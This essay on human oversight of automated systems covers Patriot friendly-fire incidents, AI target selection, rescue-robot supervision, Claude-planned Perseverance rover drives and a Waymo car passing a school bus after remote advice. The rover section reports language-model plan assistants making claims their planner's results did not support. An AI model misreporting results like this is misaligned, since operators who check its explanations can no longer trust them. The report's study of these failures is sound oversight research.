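Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made the launchers ready.

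Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and led the Army's study of the human errors in these incidents. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes what happened next. In April 2003, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the batteries prepare. The batteries under its command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

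The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Such agreement can be weak evidence, because interference that misleads one radar can also mislead another of the same type.

The safeguard failed because the officer expected to make a further decision after giving the order, but the order removed the system's last obstacle to firing. A separate "fire" command would have kept the order distinct from the decision to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how clear the evidence was beforehand.

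### What the crews believed about Patriot

The US Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by single aircraft) and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign. Patriot misclassified two of the 41,000 sorties, so two of its 11 engagements (18%) were attacks on friendly aircraft. As with the drone alarms, the share is high because real threats were rare.

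The risk was even greater when the symbol was for an anti-radiation missile, as it was for the crew that fired on the Tornado. All nine successful engagements were against ballistic missiles. The crew could not have known these totals on the third night of the war, but the planners knew that many friendly aircraft would be flying.

The Army also had evidence that the system made such mistakes. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier operational tests had revealed problems with classifying tracks, but that developers did not fully correct them and operators did not learn about them in training. The crews practised set routines and, like the participants in the drone experiments, had no experience that would have corrected their high opinion of the system. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little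 training.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That would help only if operators also had evidence to base an override on. The crew that shot down the Tornado already had the authority to hold fire, but almost everything on their screen indicated a missile.

Teaching crews to distrust the system in general would cause other errors. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. A crew needs to know which of a system's classifications are unreliable and in what conditions. A Patriot crew would have known this if someone had told them about the test results.

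### Time to override, and what policy requires

Operators do not always use the time they have to reverse a decision to fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes the investigation of a more recent case, in which a US Navy ship fired on American jets during Houthi missile attacks and shot one down. After the first report of the engagement, the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, although someone had said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

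AI now speeds up target selection as well as the response to incoming missiles. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues cited a Bloomberg report on the American use of the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran. Maven combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. It reportedly gave senior commanders the information for a decision in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period.

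These figures measure how quickly information reached a commander, not how long anyone spent checking a target. If the software only collects and sorts material faster, reviewers could have as much time as before, or more. But if the number of proposed targets grows faster than the number of reviewers, reviewers have less time for each one. In an earlier exercise of this kind, an American unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

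According to early accounts, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed suspected fighters in Gaza as targets, approved strikes after only seconds of review. Kahn and colleagues think these accounts were probably wrong, and that the way the system was used reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' rules determined how much error to tolerate, and a more careful operator could have changed little.

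Kahn and colleagues cite the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as the US policy on human oversight of force. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This requirement concerns weapon design, so it does not clearly cover software such as Maven that only proposes targets to a person. The directive also does not define what level is appropriate or set a minimum time for a review.

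A US-led political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, deals more directly with over-reliance. It urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on automation. Such training could have taught the Patriot crews about the misclassifications found in tests, but it would not have given the crew that fired on the Tornado the missing codes or a view of the wider airspace.

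## Search-and-rescue robots: confirming finds and taking over control

A Patriot crew had about a minute to check one classification, whereas the supervisor of several rescue robots may receive dozens of possible finds in an hour and has to check them while directing the robots. DARPA, a US defence research agency, tested people on both tasks at once in its Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million competition in searching underground courses.

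In the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, eight teams each had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including mannequins representing survivors, backpacks, phones and gas-filled rooms. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots during the run, and the robots often drove out of radio range. A team scored a point for naming the type of object correctly and placing it within 5 metres of its true position. Each team could send only 45 reports, and each wrong guess used one up.

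This was AI-assisted inference because the robots' detectors first identified possible objects and the supervisor then decided what to submit. Unlike most rescue operators, the supervisor learned immediately whether a report was right. If a report failed, the feedback did not show whether the type or position was wrong, or whether there was no object there.

### One find, from camera to score

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari et al., 2022) describes how the winning team's four walking robots detected and located objects. On each robot, a neural network examined the camera images about three times a second. When it detected a helmet, for example, it drew a box around it and gave a probability. The software then traced lines from the pixels in the box into the robot's 3D map and took the median of the points where they met a surface as the helmet's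 position.

Later detections near that point counted as the same object, and each one updated the probabilities of the possible types. When the probability of one type passed a set threshold, the robot sent a report, or stored it until it was back in radio range. Updating on every detection can make the software overconfident, because a hose that looks like a rope in one image will probably look like a rope in the next ten.

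When a report reached the base station, a sound played and the screen showed the image with its box. The supervisor could accept the report, reject it or change the type of object. An accepted report became a marker on the map, which he could then send to DARPA. The marker turned green if the report scored and red if it failed.

CERBERUS scored 23 points. For two of them the supervisor corrected the type of object, and for a third he spotted the object himself in a robot's video and clicked on it so that the robot could locate it. Without those three points, CERBERUS would have lost to CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency, which also scored 23 and lost only because its last scoring report came later. But the CERBERUS supervisor used all 45 reports, and 22 of them failed.

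The team's worst problem came from a setting that relied on the supervisor's judgement. DARPA had specified a carbon dioxide level of 3,000 parts per million for the gas-filled rooms. The team set its detectors to report at 1,500, so that a robot would detect gas from further away and the supervisor could decide where to send it. Between the 10th and 15th minutes, one robot sent 30 gas reports, many of them updated positions for the same gas as it drove closer. The reports queued in order of arrival, and the supervisor had to check them while directing the other robots. He scored no points from the 15th minute to the 33rd. False alarms can do harm even if they don't reduce the operator's trust, because they delay the good reports behind them in the queue.

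The operator was also short of time. Each time he selected a different robot, he had to request its map or sensor data, which could take several seconds to arrive. He placed only three of the eight radio relays the robots carried, and he gave the robots no new exploration goals in the last seven minutes because he was choosing which finds to submit.

Other teams also tried to reduce the demands on the supervisor's attention. CSIRO Data61's robots combined repeated detections of the same object before sending them. Team CoSTAR's screen sorted reports by "scorability", according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025). In Team Explorer, assistants reminded the operator of tasks, as *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) describes. Team MARBLE tried to reduce the need for supervision. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) calls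 its approach "autonomy-first" because each robot could operate without human intervention. Sorting seems the simplest of these measures, and it would have kept 30 gas readings from delaying a report of a possible survivor.

### Sixteen missions with and without steering

Competition results can't show how much a supervisor contributes, because every team had one. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) studied 16 missions with CSIRO Data61's robots. Four were earlier cave runs, analysed from logs. The other 12 were a controlled comparison on three outdoor courses, each with 16 hidden objects and a 30-minute limit.

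Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, did two missions on every course. In the first, they could steer the three or four robots at any time. In the second, the robots explored on their own. The operator confirmed and submitted the finds in both missions, so the comparison measures the value of steering. It does not show how the robots would do if nobody checked their detections.

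| Pair of missions | Objects found with steering | Objects found without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, but their results for the individual missions add up to 79. The higher figure apparently includes two objects that the operator reviewed after time ran out.

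Seven of the 11 extra finds come from one pair of missions. In the mission without steering, a robot got through a narrow gap, but its software then generated no task on the far side. The operator thought that a short push with the joystick or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. A safety observer also had to stop a robot that had caught some fencing. The robots found 14 objects when they explored the same course without steering for the other operator. Steering made no difference to the score in three of the six pairs, so it may mainly help to rescue the occasional run that goes badly.

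The operators drove robots by joystick for only about two minutes per mission, and mostly marked areas or goals for the robots to prioritise. With this help, the robots covered about 11% more ground. Robinson and colleagues also report fewer emergency stops per hour of robot time, but there were only two stops with operators' help and three without, far too few to compare.

Steering also slowed the checking of finds. On average, operators who could steer took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds for those who could not. In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the image until almost 11 minutes into the mission and submitted it nearly three minutes after that. A survivor earned one point, the same as a rope, so he had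 no reason under the rules to hurry. In a real rescue, this delay could matter more than several extra finds.

The difference in checking time may be partly due to the order of the missions. The objects stayed in the same places for both missions of a pair, and the mission with steering always came first. By the second mission, the operator had already seen pictures of most of the objects and could recognise them faster.

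After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. One had expected the robots to run out of time on the paths they chose, but they didn't. An operator who always takes over never sees what the robots would have done. But one demonstration can mislead. On the second course, one operator saw the robots match his score, while the other saw them find half as many objects as he had.

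The interviews also suggest that operators sometimes intervene for reasons other than what the robot has done. One said he felt more inclined to step in because trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood. Another recalled a cave run in which the operators took over because they lacked confidence in the autonomy, and their intervention caused robots to roll over.

### When novices and experts step in

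Both operators in that study were experts. In January 2026, Jiang and colleagues published a comparison of 11 novices, 11 people with some experience of AI and robotics, and five experienced operators. The study used maps and autonomy software from CSIRO Data61's work for the Challenge. Everyone watched the same recordings of a robot exploring four tunnels, and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot waypoints to drive to. When someone intervened, the recording stopped, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done with those instructions.

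The researchers built a failure into each tunnel and counted ten seconds after the robot got stuck as the right time to help. Novices, who stepped in earliest, reacted to obvious signs such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

Most people placed their waypoints close to the robot, whatever their experience, but the direction the waypoint faced also mattered. Experienced operators pointed the robot away from trouble, while the others often chose a direction that led to a detour. In the first tunnel, the others also sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the danger.

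The robot explored more ground after an intervention by an intermediate or experienced participant than it did alone. Novices' interventions made no clear difference on average, and some made the result worse. Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the advantage of the two more experienced groups, but their overall test for differences between groups gave p = 0.036, which is too weak to be compatible with those values. Because of this inconsistency, and because only five operators were experienced, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

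In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It explored well until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already searched instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The rest had presumably used their one intervention earlier, when the robot didn't need it.

Confidence was a poor guide to who should take over. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. A rule that gave control to the more confident party would often have favoured the people whose interventions helped least.

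Most participants wanted the robot to ask when it needed help. This is sensible if the robot can detect that it is stuck. It wouldn't have helped in the third tunnel, where the robot's planner had chosen the wrong route and nothing would have triggered a request.

### Software that can take control

In these missions, the operator decided when to steer. Under mixed-initiative control, the software can also change the robot's level of autonomy (how much the robot decides for itself). This could help when the operator has lost contact with the robot or is too busy to notice that it has stopped.

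Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, built a switcher for a robot with two levels. In teleoperation the operator drives with a joypad, and in autonomy the robot drives itself to a chosen point. The switcher uses a route planner with an idealised map, free of unexpected obstacles and sensor noise, to work out how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The error, e, is the difference between that speed and the robot's actual speed. To ignore brief pauses, the switcher keeps a running average, E, and updates it with each new measurement:

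new E = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × old E

Suppose E is zero when the robot stops. The error is then 0.1 metres per second, the largest value the system allows. After n updates, E equals 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ), and it passes 0.07 at the 20th update. Chiou and colleagues chose 0.07 as the threshold for a large error because it and the weight of 0.06 together best reproduced when people in an earlier experiment switched levels themselves.

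When the error is large, the software switches to the other level, with an alarm and a spoken message. It does not switch if the robot is reversing, because whoever is in control may be backing out of a corner.

The researchers tested the switcher in a simulation with 16 people and then on a real robot in a university building with 12 people. In both experiments, participants drove a set route and did a second task on the way, such as comparing pictures of rotated objects. The table gives the average time in seconds to finish the route.

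| Who could switch levels | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418.5 | 327.9 |
| Operator and software | 374.2 | 349.5 |
| Software only | 392.3 | not tested |
| Nobody (teleoperation throughout) | not tested in this experiment | 366.3 |

In the simulation, people were fastest when both they and the software could switch, and they found the work easier than when they had to do all the switching. The same people had done the "operator only" runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the 44-second improvement. The software made an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run, very few to explain so large a gain. The software may have helped partly by reassuring people. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "at least" do something meaningful.

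With the real robot, people who did all the switching themselves were clearly faster than people who could only teleoperate. Letting the software switch as well brought no measurable benefit. Shared switching averaged 22 seconds slower than operator-only switching, though that difference could be due to chance.

### The conflict for control

Participants had to search several offices for hazard signs and toy animals representing victims. The planned route led to the centre of each room, from which everything was visible. But some participants drove closer to a sign to read it, or struggled to get past a box in a doorway. The switcher detected that the robot had stopped making progress towards its goal and changed to autonomy. The operator, who hadn't finished, changed back. The software waited a couple of seconds after each change, but if the operator was still off the route, it could soon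 take over again. Chiou and colleagues call this the "conflict for control".

The number of switches fits their account. Operators who did all the switching themselves switched 9.1 times per run on average. With the software there were 15.1 switches, 3.4 made by the software and 11.7 by the operator. Operators made 2.6 more switches with the software than without it, about what one would expect if they had undone three quarters of the software's switches. But it isn't possible to tell from the averages which switches were reversals.

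Runs in which the software made more switches also took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have made more switches for people who were already struggling. Several participants said they generally trusted the switcher but sometimes found it intrusive.

In these cases, the software correctly detected that the robot had stopped moving towards its goal, but it was a mistake to infer that the operator needed help. Operators know their own intentions, so their decision should normally stand in this kind of disagreement. The case for letting the software take over is much stronger when the joypad is idle, because the operator may not be paying attention. If the joypad is moving, the software could offer to take over rather than do so automatically.

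Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software should explain its reason for switching and negotiate the handover. An operator could then refuse in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the software could insist in a critical situation. They also propose that the software should try to predict where the operator wants to go.

*A Supervised Machine Learning Approach to Operator Intent Recognition* (Tsagkournis, Panagopoulos and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of predicting where an operator is driving a robot, using recordings of four experienced operators driving a simulated one. Both methods choose the most likely destination from a list of known points. The new method gives 50 decision trees the robot's distance from each point, its direction and how fast it is approaching, and the trees vote on the destination. The older method updates the probability of each destination as the robot moves,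 using its direction and the length of the path.

In the simplest scenario, the new method was right 96% of the time and the older one 85%. With five possible destinations spread over a large area, accuracy fell to 45% for the new method and 65% for the older one. Both were right about 68% of the time when the destinations lay in a line, because a robot heading for the first could just as well be going to the second. A switcher that acted on every prediction would therefore often help the operator towards the wrong place. It would do better to leave the operator in control until one destination was clearly the most likely.

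Even imperfect predictions may be useful. Tsagkournis and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Panagopoulos and colleagues in which the older method reduced conflicts between operator and software. But both methods need a list of destinations in advance, and an operator who turns aside to read an unexpected sign is heading somewhere that isn't on the list. The software would also need to recognise when the operator isn't heading for any listed destination, and treat that as a reason not to take over.

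## The AI-planned drives of the Perseverance rover

Nobody can take over a Mars rover while it is moving, as a rescue operator can with a robot. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes mostly planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The rover's drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reviewed the routes and made small changes before sending them. This was AI-assisted inference, and the drivers had time to think, whereas some operators in the military cases had only seconds.

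A radio signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars that month. Even with a constant radio link, a driver would have seen trouble 20 minutes late, and an order to stop would have taken another 20 minutes to arrive. The second drive lasted two and a half hours at an average of about 100 metres an hour, so the rover would have covered about 65 metres in those 40 minutes.

The drivers therefore have to find mistakes before the rover moves. They normally study the terrain and lay out waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. A bad route can end a mission, as it did for an earlier rover, Spirit, which drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

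### How Claude planned the routes

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to give Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then studied images from HiRISE, a camera on a NASA spacecraft orbiting Mars, and data on the slope of the ground. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) lists bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples among the features Claude identified.

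Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, so a drive of 246 metres would need about 25 of them. It then criticised its own route, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Self-critique can catch a waypoint too close to a visible boulder, but not a hazard that the orbital images don't show, because the review uses the same evidence as the original plan.

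After the simulation and the drivers' review, JPL sent the plans to Mars through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas. The rover's AutoNav software then steered around obstacles between the waypoints.

According to the caption to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, human drivers determined the first short stretch on 10 December, using the rover's own pictures of the ground ahead. AutoNav chose the exact path, though only inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) therefore overstates Claude's part when it describes the route as planned and executed entirely by the AI.

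### Simulation as a third check

Before sending the commands, JPL ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. This gave the drivers a third assessment of the route besides Claude's and their own. Anthropic writes that the purpose was to check the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route, while JPL emphasises ensuring that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software.

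A simulation can do both, but it can only find hazards that are in its terrain model. It should catch a faulty command, or a turn that would tilt the rover too far on a known slope. But if the terrain model comes from the same orbital data that Claude used, the simulation and Claude can miss the same patch of sand, no matter how many variables the simulation includes.

A simulation can also test an operator's override before the rover moves. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant for a simulated Moon rover that has to visit several sites within 24 hours. A conventional search program chooses the route, and a language model explains the result or reruns the program with the user's changes. One plan took 20.15 hours, and 99.5% of 200 simulated runs with randomly varied speeds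 finished on time. When the researchers forced the rover to visit the sites in a different order, the plan took 24.45 hours, which is over the limit.

The drivers also need to simulate their changes to Claude's waypoints. If they edit a route after the simulation and don't run the simulation again, they send the rover an untested route.

An operator who relies on a language model to explain a plan also has to check the explanation. As assistants, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 both made claims that the planner's results did not support. GPT-5.4 was faithful to the planner's output in 90.9% of its responses and Claude Opus 4.8 in 65.3%, but a different AI judge graded each assistant, so the figures do not fairly compare the two models.

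### The corridor between the sand ripples

Anthropic reports that the drivers needed to make only minor changes. It describes one, made where the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. The drivers placed waypoints closer together there than Claude had, presumably to keep the rover near the middle of the corridor by giving AutoNav less room to deviate towards the sand.

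JPL seems to contradict this by saying that the AI used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on". But JPL lists only the orbital images and the slope data as what Claude analysed, so Anthropic's version is more likely to be right. JPL may have meant the data that drivers use to plan the longer stretches, beyond what the rover's cameras can see well.

The drivers had private information, which is evidence that one party to a disagreement has and the other lacks. This is a strong reason to override the AI because the operator doesn't have to be the better judge. Claude might read orbital images better than any driver and still place the waypoints badly in this corridor, because the images didn't show something that mattered.

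Even if most of the corridors Claude chooses from orbital images are safe, ground-level pictures can show that a particular one is much riskier than average. Suppose that 98% of the corridors are safe, and that the pictures show ripples close to the path in 60% of the unsafe corridors and 2% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 corridors, 20 are unsafe, and 12 of these show ripples. Of the 980 safe ones, about 20 show ripples. When the drivers see ripples, the chance that the corridor is unsafe therefore rises from 2% to 12 in 32, or about 38%.

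Overriding Claude by adding a waypoint also took only a little extra planning and driving time, while getting stuck could have ended the mission. If getting stuck is 1,000 times as bad as adding a waypoint, the waypoint is worth adding whenever it lowers the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. The drivers' change was right given what they could see, even though nobody knows whether Claude's original waypoints would have led the rover into the sand.

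An operator who overrides an AI because of new evidence has to know what evidence the AI already had. The Patriot computer had already taken the Tornado's missing reply into account, so the missing reply was not new evidence for the crew. JPL's team had supplied Claude's inputs, so the team could tell which pictures Claude had not seen.

An operator's private information justifies an override only when it bears on the decision. The rover's cameras show nearby ground best and can't see behind a ridge or a large boulder. If the drivers had objected to a waypoint in a place that only the orbiter had photographed, they would have been judging from the same images as Claude. They might still have been right, but they would have needed some reason to think they read such images better than Claude did.

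### What the rover can see for itself

AutoNav also has private information, because it takes its pictures during the drive. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) describes how it photographs the terrain while rolling, builds a 3D map of the hazards and plots a course between waypoints, processing 600,000 measurement points with every look. In the animation that accompanies JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, black lines show the paths the rover is evaluating from moment to moment. A detour around a rock that nobody on Earth could see has the same kind of justification as the drivers' decision at the corridor.

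Sand is harder for the rover's navigation system to assess. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the system finds geometrically safe paths, but that geometry alone doesn't fully capture how a vehicle interacts with the ground, including whether its wheels may slip. Loose sand can be smooth and almost level, so the drivers' review may have been the last check likely to catch the danger at the corridor.

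That makes the time available for review especially valuable. The drivers can spend another hour on a doubtful stretch without putting the parked rover in greater danger, though they lose some driving time. They can look at more pictures, move a waypoint and run the simulation again. If AI planning succeeds, they could have less time to review each route, because Anthropic expects the time saved to let them fit in more drives.

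### If Claude had seen the ground-level images

If Claude had seen the ground-level pictures, it might have divided the route more finely itself, and the drivers would have had nothing to override. If it had still kept its original waypoints, the drivers would have had a weaker case for changing them, because both Claude and the drivers would have seen the ripples and disagreed about how dangerous they were.

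In the example, the risk rose from 2% to 38% because the pictures were evidence Claude had not seen. If Claude had seen them, and 98% of the corridors it still chose after seeing such ripples were safe, the risk would be 2%, and raising it because of the same ripples would count them twice. To justify an override, the drivers would need evidence that they judge sand better than Claude, such as a record of earlier corridors where the two disagreed. The serious consequences of getting stuck might still justify an extra waypoint, even if the drivers accepted Claude's estimate.

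AI models can already use pictures of this kind. In *OWLS*, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, a written description of ground that a rover can cross. The model scored every pixel of a single camera image, and their program turned the scores into a map of how fast the rover could go in each place. A planner then looked for the quickest route. The researchers tested the method on a physical rover, on simulated Mars and Moon rovers over 200 artificial terrains, and on real planetary images. The method needed no special training for the task.

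When there is no hurry, an operator who has information the AI lacks could share it and ask for a new plan before overriding. If the AI changes the route, the disagreement is over, but if it doesn't, the operator knows that the AI reads the same evidence differently. The team should also keep the first plan, because the AI's second judgement is less independent of the operator's.

### What the demonstration cannot show

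Two successful drives are very little evidence about safety. If routes like these led to serious trouble one time in five, two drives in a row would still avoid it 64% of the time. The drivers also corrected the route, and AutoNav avoided obstacles, so the two drives don't show how Claude's original waypoints would have worked without those corrections.

There were no comparison plans either. Nobody has reported what route the drivers would have chosen for the same ground, or how many changes a colleague would have made to the drivers' route. "Minor changes" could mean two waypoints or ten. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the planning time, but they have given no measured times. It is unclear whether the estimate includes reviewing the plan or preparing the material for Claude.

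The main accounts come from the two organisations that ran the demonstration, and both had reasons to present it as a success. The override at the corridor appears only in Anthropic's account and in press reports that repeat it. Anthropic had little reason to invent a correction to its own product, so the event is believable. But the company may have picked a flattering example, since an error caused by missing pictures is easier to excuse than a misjudgement of pictures that Claude had seen.

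JPL and Anthropic do not appear to have published a technical paper on the drives. Ho and colleagues, who work on closely related problems, cited only JPL's news release in November 2026. There is better evidence on another AI system on the same rover, the On Board Planner. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that it reduces wasted time and energy by making scheduling decisions on the spot. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports on a paper that found scientific productivity rose by more than 10%. The planner decides when the rover does things, so its success is not evidence about Claude's routes.

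Neither organisation seems to have announced another AI-planned drive in 2026. In October, when Perseverance passed 45 kilometres and set the record for distance driven on another world, JPL still said that planners on Earth choose the rover's waypoints. That general description doesn't rule out further trials.

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. It is not publicly known whether the order affected any rover drives. NASA told FedScoop that it would meet the six-month deadline (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*). The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, said a court paused the order on 26 March.

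JPL could learn much more without putting the rover at risk. For the next 50 drives, Claude and the drivers could each plan a route without seeing the other's, and other drivers could assess both without knowing who planned which. The rover would follow only the route that passed the usual review. If the team also recorded every correction and what evidence Claude lacked, it would learn how often the drivers overrode Claude because they saw more evidence and how often because they interpreted the same images differently.

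## Waymo and the stopped school bus: when the robot asks and the human is wrong

On 12 January 2026, an empty robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and queried a person in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The person answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding. The human's inference was wrong in this case, whereas Perseverance's drivers corrected an AI because they had seen something it had not.

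### The stop on East Oltorf Street

The car belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stood in the right westbound lane of a road with no central divider, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed on the Waymo car's side of the road before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and so did the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was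 no crash.

This sequence is well supported because the bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. But the NTSB's account does not explain why the agent said "No". The agent may have had a poor image, misread the question, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the signals were off. Glare may also have played a part, since the weather was clear, the sun had risen less than half an hour earlier, and the car was facing roughly towards it.

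The account also doesn't describe what the car's sensors indicated, what probability it assigned to the signals being active, or whether it would have moved without an answer. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is premature because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

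### Who answers when a robotaxi asks

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while the vehicle's own software keeps driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares this assistance to the help dispatchers give human lorry drivers. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, was one of seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

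According to Waymo's reply, about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. This ratio is possible because agents don't watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a request, the system passes it to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Some agents also do more than answer questions. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

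An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves its question before the answer arrives. Waymo also says that a car may send a question even when it could confidently proceed, so the question in Austin doesn't prove that the car was highly uncertain.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's staff, compares the companies' replies. The table combines the report's delay figures with what the companies wrote about bad advice.

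| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds | What the vehicle does with bad advice, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | Checks every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Does not proceed if it detects a risk, such as an object in its path |
| Nuro | 200 | Overrides input that could create a safety risk |
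| Tesla | Not given | Accepts remote commands only within set safety limits |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Can reject a suggestion if it "deems it appropriate" |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | Does not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk |

Tesla's agents can also drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets agents prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says it has used the tool only in training.

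All seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents intervene. In his report, Markey also criticises Waymo for using overseas agents without US driving licences, and asks whether the agent in the Austin incident had a licence or was looking at an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to explain the agent's mistake. The agent was in Michigan, and the concern about licences applies to Waymo's agents abroad. A delay of 150 milliseconds matters little when the car and the bus are both stationary. Even a picture several seconds old would have shown the stop arms if they were already out when the camera took it.

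The report's claim that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurances about bad advice is better supported. Most of those assurances are about physical danger. A car can check a suggested path for cyclists or parked vehicles, and Waymo describes one that delayed a suggested move because a cyclist was coming. In Austin, the agent gave the car false information rather than a dangerous path. If the road ahead was clear, a check for obstacles would not have stopped the car from driving on illegally. To catch the error, the car would have had to compare the agent's "No" with its own evidence about the signals.

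### Recalls and other school-bus incidents

Most of the known school bus incidents have not been linked to remote advice. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running at pick-up and drop-off times, citing 19 violations. Topka (2025), writing for the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

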